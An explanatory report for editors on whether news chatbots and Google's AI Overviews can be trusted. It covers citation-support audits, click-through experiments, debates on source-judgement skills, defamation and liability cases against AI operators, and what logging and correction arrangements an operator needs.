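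Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that isn't sure enough to answer in full can still hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask a question. In their birthday example, "sometime in autumn" would have been true, while the exact date was a guess. In the original postal-vote example, the chatbot isn't sure enough of 3 May to state it as the deadline, but the other two possible dates are later, so a resident who registers by 3 May will be in time whichever date is right. The chatbot could tell her that it can't confirm the deadline, advise her to register by 3 May and give her the council's number.

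The chatbot may also refuse some groups of readers more often than others. If a model has less information about small towns because people have written less about them, a fixed threshold will make it decline more questions from their residents, who may also have fewer other sources. Overall coverage of 90 per cent could mean 98 per cent in the cities and 50 per cent in the villages. The editor should record coverage and error rate together for each group of readers. When she decides which council notices to add to the chatbot's search, she should start with the towns where it declines most often.

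## Checking whether readers can verify the answer

A chatbot will give some wrong answers however well it decides when to abstain. Software can catch all of them before anyone reads them, but only for a few kinds of question. No such software exists for most of what the public asks, so readers have to check the answers themselves, with a few links and little time.

### When a test catches every error

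Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,633. A program could draw a number at random between 2 and 92, divide 8,633 by it, and print the two factors only if there is no remainder. Just one of those 91 numbers works, so about 99 per cent of the draws are wrong. The program discards those draws, so it never prints a wrong answer, and it eventually prints 89 × 97.

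Mathematicians can use language models in the same way. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a form a computer can read. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails, so readers don't have to trust whoever wrote the steps. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of writing a valid proof at each attempt, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99 per cent chance of including one, and the kernel will identify it. Random sampling helps here because greedy decoding would normally write the same failed proof 500 times.

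People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Testing code leaves a similar gap. Emily Bender accepts that running the code would catch many wrong answers, but doubts that someone who gets code from a chatbot could spot a security flaw in it.

A test that lets through some wrong answers gives a much weaker guarantee than an exact test, which lets through none. Suppose a test passes every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, only about 0.6 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right 1 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of the answers that pass are wrong.

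Some public information has a nearly exact test. A council sets its own postal-vote deadline, so software can compare the chatbot's date with the council's database and block any answer that differs. The remaining risk is a mistake in the database. But no program can confirm how many people died in an earthquake, or whether a child who has bumped her head needs a doctor, because somebody has to gather and weigh the evidence.

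Publishers usually attach links instead. A link protects readers only if they open it and it leads to a real page that supports the claim.

### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Linking to a page that exists is the easy part of making an answer verifiable, although some products have failed at it. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a February 2025 test in which researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Of the 200 citations from xAI's Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. Those products are long out of date, and software can test whether a link opens before showing it, so an editor can reasonably insist on no dead links.

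Support is harder to establish, and three teams have audited it in Google's AI Overviews.

#### Short factual questions

The startup Oumi ran its audit at the request of the *New York Times*. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI compiled, and made 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Software captured each overview and the passages it linked to. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the passages supported each sentence of the overview.

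According to the Miami Herald, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent between the two rounds. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 per cent. The share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 to 40 per cent. Readers who relied only on what they could confirm from the links got fewer correct answers in February, although readers who believed every overview got more.

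Some of the errors show that readers' ability to check an answer depends on the linked pages. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. It linked to a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so a careful reader could have opened all three and still not known the answer. Asked whether and when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview reported no record of it but linked to the Hall's own page, which listed him, so a reader could have caught the error by opening that link.

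A page can also support a false claim. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up, in which he ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs and cited his victory.

Google objects that the test contains mistakes and unrealistic questions, and prefers a version that its own staff corrected, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3 per cent of each other. That answers the objection about mistakes fairly well, but not the one about unrealistic questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate should be higher than on easier questions. It also notes that nobody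 checked whether ordinary search results would have served people better.

Oumi also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools for building models like HallOumi. Its staff checked the judge's work on 25 accurate overviews by hand and found that it had made few mistakes, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. A bigger problem is that Oumi compared the overviews only with the highlighted passages. If the supporting sentence was further down the page, the claim counted as unsupported, even though a patient reader would have found it.

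#### Trending searches

Xu and colleagues, who used trending queries to measure how often overviews appear, avoided that problem by using the full text of the cited pages. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 single facts and had an AI model compare each fact with every page that the overview cited. By this check, 11.0 per cent of the facts were unsupported. For 4.1 per cent of all the facts, a cited page contradicted the fact or the cited pages disagreed with one another. Another 7.0 per cent appeared on none of the pages (the total differs slightly because of rounding).

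One overview stated that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, though according to its own source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another named AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, and none of the pages it cited mentioned AXS. A reader who opened the links could correct the first error, but could not tell whether the AXS claim was false or came from another source.

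The true rate may be lower than 11 per cent. The team could not collect posts from social media sites, which many overviews cite. If those posts supported every doubtful fact in the overviews that cited them, the rate would drop to about 5.3 per cent. Weather pages were also hard to check, because the forecast had often changed by the time the software fetched the page.

In reply, Google told Huo that overviews sometimes draw on several pages, and that the system may run related searches and combine the results. The study had already allowed for several pages by checking each fact against all of them. The missing facts may well have come from the extra searches, but a reader can't check a fact against a page that the overview doesn't link to.

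#### Health questions

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 health questions to Google from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a separate marking guide for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4 per cent of the questions.

The team used an earlier version of Oumi's model to check whether cited pages supported the statements attached to them. The model found support for 47.1 per cent of the statements. People who checked 100 of its verdicts disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support that the model had missed. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 56.7 per cent of cited statements had support, with a margin from 45 to 69 per cent. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included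 advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

These percentages leave out factual statements with no citation, which made up about a fifth of all text units in the overviews. If we include those and the statements whose cited pages the software could not fully read, a reader could confirm between 35 and 48 per cent of the factual statements by following the links beside them.

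Overviews had no links for 6.4 per cent of low-risk questions and 17.6 per cent of high-risk ones, such as those about possible emergencies, the opposite of what an editor would want. Long questions explain part of the pattern. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, overviews without links were rarer and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

#### Why the three figures differ

| | Short factual questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
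|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2025, February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| What the checker judged | Each sentence | Each single fact | Each statement with a citation |
| What it compared that with | Highlighted passages only | Full text of every cited page | The pages cited for that statement |
| Share with support | 67 per cent | 89 per cent | 57 per cent, after correction |

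The failure rate depends heavily on the unit counted. If a sentence contains three facts and one has no support, counting by sentence gives one failure out of one, while counting by fact gives one out of three. Counting whole overviews removes this difference, and the first two audits then give similar results. Among the trending searches, 42 per cent of overviews had support for every fact. Among Oumi's correct answers in February, 44 per cent had support for every sentence. The similarity is partly luck, since the questions and checkers were different, but it does mean that "11 per cent" and "56 per cent" measure different things.

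The gap on health is harder to explain. Health was the best category in the trending searches, with 95 per cent of facts supported, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were more complex, but that probably explains only a little of the gap, because their support rate before correction was 52 per cent on the simplest questions and 46 per cent on the most complex. The stricter checker and the rule that a statement's own citation must support it look like better explanations.

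The rule in the health audit is closest to what readers do. Someone who doubts a sentence will open the link beside it but is unlikely to search the other seven pages. An editor who audits her own chatbot should therefore check each claim against its own link. She should report claims with no link separately, because otherwise citing less could raise the chatbot's score.

#### Support and accuracy

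Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better support were no more accurate or complete by the physicians' marking guides. The correlation was 0.01, and overviews with no sources scored about the same as those with some. On the shorter questions there was a very weak relationship (0.06).

Missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that overviews lost under the marking guides. An overview can fully match its sources and still omit a warning sign that a physician would have mentioned, and checking its links won't reveal the omission. The study didn't test whether individual statements were true more often when they had support, which is what a reader who clicks a link wants to know. Its results therefore don't show that checking links is pointless.

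To explain the result, the team suggests that the web pages may be out of date, the model may answer mostly from its training data, or the system may write the answer before looking for matching pages. In the last two cases, a reader could learn little from the links about where the answer came from. An editor can test her own system for this with the altered copy of the council's notice suggested earlier.

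### Whether readers open the links

In Pew Research Center's browsing records, people clicked a link inside the overview on about 1 per cent of visits. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyse the same records in more detail in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of pages with an overview, compared with 16 per cent of pages without one. They also clicked ordinary results less often when there was an overview. Both differences remained after the researchers allowed for the query's length and form and each person's habits.

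Even so, records like these can't show that overviews cause people to click less, because Google may show overviews mainly for questions that need only a short answer, where people would have clicked less anyway. The researchers also collected the results pages in April 2025, some weeks after people made the searches, so a few may have seen something different. And they counted clicks on only the first three links in each overview.

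Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, addressed the question of cause with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual. A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many dropped out or found ways around it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory. Over 95 per cent of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

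| When Google had an overview to show | Overview visible | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72 per cent | 54 per cent |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks by 38 per cent. When Google had no overview for a search, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the drop. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision changed the figure to 39.8 per cent. The experiment did not cover phones, and people who take paid online studies may not search like everyone else.

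Without an overview, people often have to open a page to get the answer, so many of the lost clicks were for reading rather than verifying. Clicks on the links inside overviews are a better guide to verification. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that these links drew about 8 per cent of all clicks. If that means 8 per cent of the 0.38 clicks per search, it comes to about three clicks in every hundred searches, which is higher than Pew's figure but still very low.

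Suppose 10,000 residents see the wrong postal-vote deadline beside a link to a notice that gives the right one. At Pew's rate, about 100 of them open the notice, and at the higher rate, about 300 do. At least 9,700 people therefore never see the correct date in the notice, though some may already know it or find it elsewhere.

An editor can address this by having the chatbot print the sentence from the council's notice directly under its answer, where residents can read it without clicking. Software can check the quotation exactly and block it unless the same words appear in the same order on the cited page, so this part of the answer could be tested the way a proof can. The check wouldn't guarantee that the sentence is current or that it means the same out of context. Google's advice about seizures consisted entirely of words from a good source, but the software had dropped the heading they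 appeared under. Still, a resident who sees "10 May 2025" in the quotation, when the election is in 2026, has a chance to notice that it's out of date.

Opening the linked page isn't always enough to verify an answer either. A parent who follows a link to a pharmacology paper may not recognise the right dose even if the paper contains it. An editor would learn more about verifiability by testing her readers than by counting citations. She could give a few dozen of them a mix of right and wrong answers with links, allow two minutes for each answer, and count how many errors they find.

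### Whether readers lose practice in judging sources

Bender and Shah think that checking an answer matters even when it contains no errors. In her 2024 post, Bender describes someone who types a medical question into an ordinary search engine and gets links to a university medical centre, the health site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum for people with the same condition. The searcher has to decide what each source is good for. Over the years she learns which ones to trust, and she may meet others with her condition on the forum. She does none of this if a chatbot gives her the answer, even if the answer is right.

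The argument would apply just as well to a librarian who just told people the answer. It is also much stronger for questions on which sources disagree. A person wondering whether to take a supplement has dozens of conflicting sources to weigh, while a resident who wants the postal-vote deadline has none, because the council sets the date.

It also depends on what people would do with a page of links. The field experiment partly supports Bender, since people visited more websites when the overviews were removed. But 54 per cent of searches without overviews still ended without a click to any outside site. Clicks increased most for the top result, followed by the second and third. People seem more likely to take whatever Google puts first than to compare a medical centre with a television doctor. Some searchers do compare sources as Bender describes, but they may be a minority.

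#### Starting with a chatbot

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, has spent years teaching people to judge sources. In his best-known method, SIFT, students stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace a claim to its original context. He told Huo that chatbots with web access are a "good way for users to start", and that he now prefers them to search engines for finding sources in fields he doesn't know. He likes that they sometimes assess sources openly, which a page of links doesn't do. When researchers asked about an online petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

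Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a lesson built on this idea. Students begin with a news story about a study that seems to show chocolate improves memory. They follow the links to the study and discover that its highlights are about flavanols, not chocolate. Next they ask the AI for a table of the evidence for the claim, with the objections to each piece of evidence and its strength. Then they discuss the table in pairs and look into whatever seems doubtful.

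Caulfield expects the complaint that the AI has done the students' thinking. He answers that beginners lack the years of experience needed to come up with those objections, but can investigate them once they have them. He calls the AI's output a "preliminary map". According to Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, a report on his November 2025 talk, he accepts that students don't retain information when AI or Google does the work for them. He also warns that a chatbot blends its sources into an "information smoothie", so nobody can tell where any one part came from. He therefore tells students to pick a piece of the answer and trace it to an original source.

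The strongest example of what this can achieve comes from Caulfield's own work, described in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*. Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, had stated that physics is traditionally the first award presented at the Nobel ceremony. PolitiFact's fact-checkers thought this was wrong, believing that medicine had come first in recent years. Caulfield put the claim to a paid version of Claude with a long set of his own instructions. Claude replied that Grokipedia was right, and that PolitiFact might have confused the order in which the prizes are announced with the order at the ceremony. Caulfield checked the ceremony programme and then the video, and physics did come first. PolitiFact confirmed this with the Nobel Foundation and updated its article.

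The free version of Google's AI Mode failed on the same claim by mixing up the two orders. Caulfield had also taught fact-checking for about fifteen years, and his instructions were 3,500 words long. The case is therefore good evidence that an expert with AI can find an error other experts missed, but weak evidence about someone who asks a free chatbot only once. The answer that person gets can also vary by chance. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, discusses another of Caulfield's examples, in which AI Mode usually handled a piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally repeated it. Caulfield's remedy is to follow up by asking for the evidence for and against, which helps only people who know to do it.

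#### What would decide it

Bender and Caulfield both want people to reach the sources, and both think that a person who accepts the first answer learns little. They disagree mainly about whether a chatbot's answer leads people to the sources or replaces them. Outside a classroom, the click figures support Bender's view that it replaces them. Caulfield's account is plausible for a class where the teacher makes everybody open the links, but he offers it as a teacher's experience, not a controlled comparison.

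Clicks can't show whether people lose the skill of judging sources, though. Agarwal and Sen found that hiding the overviews did not change how easy people thought it was to find information or how good they thought the results were. This suggests readers would not much miss the overviews, but it doesn't measure how well they judge sources, and two weeks is probably too short for that skill to grow or fade.

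A longer version of the same experiment could measure it. For a school year, researchers could hide AI answers from a third of several thousand students, leave a third alone, and teach the rest to trace and question what the AI tells them. At the end, every student would judge a set of unfamiliar websites using ordinary search without AI. If the students without AI answers did clearly better than those left alone, Bender would be right that people lose something by getting AI answers, even correct ones. If those two groups did equally well, the practice she wants to protect was probably not happening on the results page. To support Caulfield's method, the taught group would have to come out ahead, ideally also ahead of a fourth group given the same number of lessons on ordinary search, since otherwise the improvement might come from the teaching rather than the chatbot.

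## Establishing who corrects errors and answers for them

Readers who don't open the links will miss many errors, so someone else has to find those errors and put them right. Bender rejects the comparison with human error because people are accountable for what they say. She adds that readers expect a person to have particular experience and expertise, not to know everything. (Her main objection, that the comparison dehumanises people, isn't about whether readers get reliable information.)

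If a journalist gets something wrong, a reader can ask what she based it on, she can publish a correction, and a court can make her or her employer pay damages. A reader can also ask a chatbot what a claim is based on, but the chatbot generates its answer the same way it generated the claim.

### What journalists answer for

Journalists' codes of conduct cover how reporters check and correct their work, and don't set a maximum error rate. The American Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to verify information before releasing it and to correct mistakes promptly and prominently. The Editors' Code, which many British newspapers follow, requires them to take care over accuracy and to correct significant inaccuracies. A reporter who checked with two witnesses has followed these codes even if both witnesses were wrong, while one who invented a quotation has broken them even if it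 turned out to match the speaker's words. In this respect the codes are closer to the rule that people should assert only what they know than to an error threshold.

Liability under American defamation law also depends on what the publisher did. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official who sues over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court later extended the rule to other public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it let states set an easier standard for private people to meet, as long as the standard required some fault. Most states chose negligence. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's commentary *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), courts judge negligence by what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill and experience would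 have done.

In England, a person suing for defamation doesn't have to prove fault, but a publisher can defend even a false statement under section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. The publisher must show that the statement concerned a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. Courts consider what checks the journalist made and whether she asked the other side for comment. If nobody at a company has read a chatbot's answer, it is hard to see who could have held that belief.

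Two newspapers can therefore print the same false sentence and only one be liable. This is the strongest part of Bender's reply. A chatbot could be wrong less often than a newspaper and still have nobody who checks, explains or corrects what it publishes.

### How rarely newspapers correct

Newspapers correct very few of their mistakes. Scott Maier followed up his accuracy survey by looking for corrections in ten American newspapers. Slate reported in 2007 that people cited in the papers' stories had found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, and that the papers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9 per cent. No paper corrected more than 4.2 per cent of its faulty stories.

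Maier took these people's word for what was wrong. The reporters might have disagreed, since those in Tillinghast's study accepted only 46 per cent of complaints about facts. But even if only 46 per cent of the 1,220 stories contained real errors, the papers would have corrected only about 4 per cent of those stories.

Complaining made little difference to whether a story was corrected. Only 130 people said they had asked for a correction, and they got four, a rate of 3 per cent. The other 19 corrections came from about 1,090 stories whose sources hadn't complained, a rate of just under 2 per cent. Newswatch reports Maier's possible explanations: people may not have known whom to tell, and journalists may have ignored complaints because they didn't want to admit mistakes in public.

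An easy way to complain seems to increase corrections. The *New York Times* printed about one a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by email and a toll-free phone number. Slate's columnist attributes the rise more to these invitations than to worse reporting. A long list of corrections can therefore be a good sign, and an editor should be suspicious of a chatbot supplier that has never issued a correction.

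#### What rare accountability is good for

Corrections at this rate barely reduce the number of errors that readers believe. If 48 per cent of stories contain a factual error and newspapers correct 2 per cent of those stories, about 47 per cent of all stories still have an uncorrected error.

The threat of a lawsuit can change how a publisher works even if people rarely sue. To use invented numbers, suppose one story in 1,000 would lead to a $200,000 libel judgment, and a legal check costing $50 per story would prevent it. The publisher can't tell in advance which story it will be, but checking all 1,000 would cost $50,000, so it is worth checking every story to avoid one likely judgment.

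This works only if someone could sue, which isn't the case for many errors. A wrong postal-vote deadline, for example, defames no one, and readers who act on false general information also have a poor chance in court. In 1991, an American appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, holding that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

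The law therefore protects a story's subjects much better than its readers. Bender's reply is strong when a chatbot makes claims about a named person, but weaker when it gets deadlines, doses or opening hours wrong, because newspapers seldom have to answer for those mistakes either.

### Whether an operator can answer for a chatbot

A language model can't pay damages, but a chatbot's operator could take responsibility for its false statements, as newspapers already do for unsigned articles and agency reports. Courts have begun to decide when operators must do so.

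In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer misinformed by the chatbot it operated. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its answer gave customers 90 days from the ticket's issue to apply, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. When the airline refused a refund, Moffatt claimed $880.

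Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt, the customer, had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

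Mondaq's *A word of caution* notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. It may have given prewritten replies. Either way, the airline was responsible. But the airline's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with its customer, so a newspaper with a free chatbot might not owe its readers the same duty.

#### The argument that releasing a chatbot is negligent

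The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely stated that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up.

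The judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. A reader in Riehl's position, who knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen its warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown negligence, let alone the actual malice that he had to prove as a public figure. Walters also conceded that he had lost nothing.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew the system would hallucinate. This is in effect a legal version of the categorical judgement. The judge answered that his argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been, which is strict liability, not negligence. She noted that Walters had found no case holding a publisher negligent merely because it knew it could make a mistake.

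OpenAI had warned users that the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" could cause errors, Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. The judge counted such warnings as part of the company's reasonable care.

The ruling gives little guidance about careless operators because Walters offered no evidence of what a careful operator would do and did not challenge OpenAI's expert. Goldman points out that if courts measure OpenAI against industry practice, OpenAI will largely set its own standard.

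An editor who prints a chatbot's false claim can't expect the same protection. The American think tank AEI (2025) argues that someone defamed this way has a better chance of successfully suing the newspaper than the chatbot's maker.

#### What changes after a complaint

Actual malice is difficult to prove when a model has only just generated a false sentence, because the company can hardly know that it is false, but an earlier complaint can change that. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, many of them accusing him of serious crimes. He had complained publicly about earlier statements in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first of the 22.

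In July 2026 the court refused Google's request to dismiss the case. It reasoned that the letters might have reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people might then have done nothing. At that stage Starbuck needed to show only that this was possible, so the decision doesn't establish that Google was at fault.

Starbuck claims that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google called the figure unreliable, and the court accepted it for now only because it might be true. A journalist asked how many people had read her story could look up the circulation figures, but a chatbot may generate a plausible number, so anyone investigating an error needs the operator's records.

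James Keene, an author, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois. He alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence, that he complained within days, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In September 2026 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene has since added further statements to the suit from June to September 2026, one of which repeats the life-sentence claim. He too must prove actual malice, and his allegations remain unproven.

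Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case. It appears to be a private business, so it would probably need to prove only negligence, and it says it can show losses. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews that described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. Wolf River says none of the cited pages mentioned such a lawsuit. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's account of a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were false.

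Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. The ruling left the question of fault to the state court.

### European rulings and complaints

Munich Regional Court I (2026) took a much stricter view of AI Overviews. In January 2026, a search combining a Munich publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme produced an overview that called the publisher known for disreputable business practices. In May, the court ordered Google to stop making certain false claims about the publisher and a subsidiary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

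The Munich court treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The software had combined material from several pages into a new answer, and some of its claims appeared on none of those pages. If the court had treated Google as only passing on other people's words, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over those claims.

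Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. As Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW, the judges replied that the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable.

The Georgia and Munich courts therefore disagreed about how much a warning achieves, but they were also deciding different kinds of claim. Walters wanted damages, which required fault, while the publishers wanted an injunction, which German courts can grant against someone who spread a damaging falsehood even if they weren't careless. The Georgia judge also considered a single well-informed reader, while the Munich judges considered people who glance at an answer and move on.

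The Munich order may not last, since Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). In September 2025 a Frankfurt court had refused an order against Google over an overview about a medical procedure. The court found that the overview wasn't false when read in full, but accepted that Google could be liable for a false one.

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. The Austrian campaign group noyb has filed two complaints about ChatGPT under this rule. In one, filed in 2024, it said that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block information about that person but couldn't correct the date.

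In 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator about a ChatGPT answer containing the false claim that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children, along with true details about his family and home town. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. These are complaints, not findings against OpenAI. The duty covers only personal data, so it wouldn't help a resident who received the wrong voting deadline.

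### Correcting an answer that nobody kept

A newspaper prints its correction for roughly the same readers who saw the mistake. Most of the newspapers Maier studied put corrections in a fixed place on page two or three, and nearly all the corrections also went into the electronic archive. Some readers will miss the notice, but everyone can agree on what the newspaper printed.

A chatbot's operator may not know what it has to correct. If the operator in the original postal-vote example keeps no records, it can't tell which of the 5,000 residents saw a wrong date, or what date each of them saw. A person or company may also be unaware of a false answer about them. The solar company Wolf River found out from former customers after its sales staff had noticed cancelled contracts, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

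Random sampling makes this harder. An employee who investigates a complaint by asking the same question once has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the correct date, and might then conclude that the resident was mistaken. Confirming a repair is also harder. If the wrong date still comes up in 2 per cent of answers, the employee would have to ask 149 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. She should also try different wordings, because a fix for one question may not work for another.

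Greedy decoding would make errors easier to reproduce, though the answer could still change if the search returned different pages. A saved copy of each answer preserves the error even if it can't be reproduced. Moffatt could prove the chatbot's answer only because of a screenshot, and an operator shouldn't rely on its readers to take one.

With good records, a chatbot's operator could correct errors better than a newspaper, which can't tell who read a particular paragraph. The operator could find every conversation that contained the wrong deadline and send a correction to just those users.

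These records also create a privacy risk, since people ask chatbots about their health and debts. An operator can reduce it by storing answers without names, letting readers leave an email address if they want corrections, and deleting the records once they are no longer useful. Records of answers about postal voting, for example, might stop being useful a few months after the election.

### What an operator needs

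An editor can test an operator's arrangements before the public uses the system.

| What the operator needs | What it should cover | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The question, exact answer, time, model version and any pages fetched | Ask for the full record of an answer from last week |
| Reporting channel | Complaints from readers and from people the answers describe | Report a planted error and time the response |
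| Correction deadline | One time limit for blocking a false answer and another for repairing it | Repeat the question, in several wordings, after the repair |
| Notice to those affected | A message to people who received the error, and a public list of corrections | Count how many volunteers receive the message |
| A responsible person | Someone with the authority to switch the system off | Call that person at a weekend |

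The Munich case shows how a reporting channel can fail. The publishers' lawyers emailed a formal complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google sent an apparently automated reply the same day, saying that the address couldn't process the complaint and directing them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

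If a chatbot gave 40 residents a day the wrong voting deadline, a 22-day delay would misinform 880 people. The operator should therefore block a disputed answer before investigating it. In the meantime, the chatbot can send residents to the council's notice. The time limit for blocking should be a few hours when the voting deadline is close, but could be a few days for an error in a local history article.

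Article 19 of the EU's GDPR already requires organisations that correct someone's personal data to notify everyone they disclosed it to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An operator that keeps no logs could claim that this is impossible, so an editor should decide what records to keep before launch. If she buys the system from a supplier, the contract should give her access to the logs, because she can't correct an answer that only the supplier can see.

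## Deciding which tasks need a flat rule

Full logs and a fast correction process can't restore a vote that a resident missed because of a wrong answer. For some tasks, an editor may therefore do better to forbid generated answers than to keep measuring them against an error threshold. She might do so because generated text can't do the job, however accurate it is, or because a chatbot could do the job but a ban leads to less harm than judging each answer. She should know which reason applies, because a more accurate chatbot can make the ban unnecessary only in the second case.

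### Jobs that generated text can't do

A direct quotation reports someone's exact words. Suppose a council leader told a meeting, "We will look at the deadline again." If a chatbot puts "we will reconsider the deadline" between quotation marks, it has misquoted her, although the meaning is much the same. Models often generate the right words, but those words count as a quotation only because they match the recording. Once software has confirmed the match, it doesn't matter that a model generated them. The rule should therefore be that nothing goes between quotation marks unless it matches the source exactly. A chatbot can follow this rule by using the exact-match check described earlier.

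A record is official because of who issues it. A chatbot can state the correct vote totals, but only an election official can certify them. News organizations can't certify them either. The Associated Press is usually right when it declares a winner, but its call doesn't put anyone in office. Any person or machine outside the election office can only repeat the certified figures and name the official who certified them.

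Some decisions belong to the reader. A resident who let a model fill in her ballot would not have chosen a candidate herself, even if the model could predict, 999 times in 1,000, which one she would choose after a month's thought. The same goes for agreeing to an operation.

These exclusions hold whatever the system's error rate, but random draws aren't the reason for them, since a deterministic device such as a pocket calculator can't certify an election either. They are also much narrower than the categorical judgement that stochastic generation rules a system out of informing the public. A chatbot may still explain what a certified result means or which meeting a quotation came from.

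### When a ban works better than judging each answer

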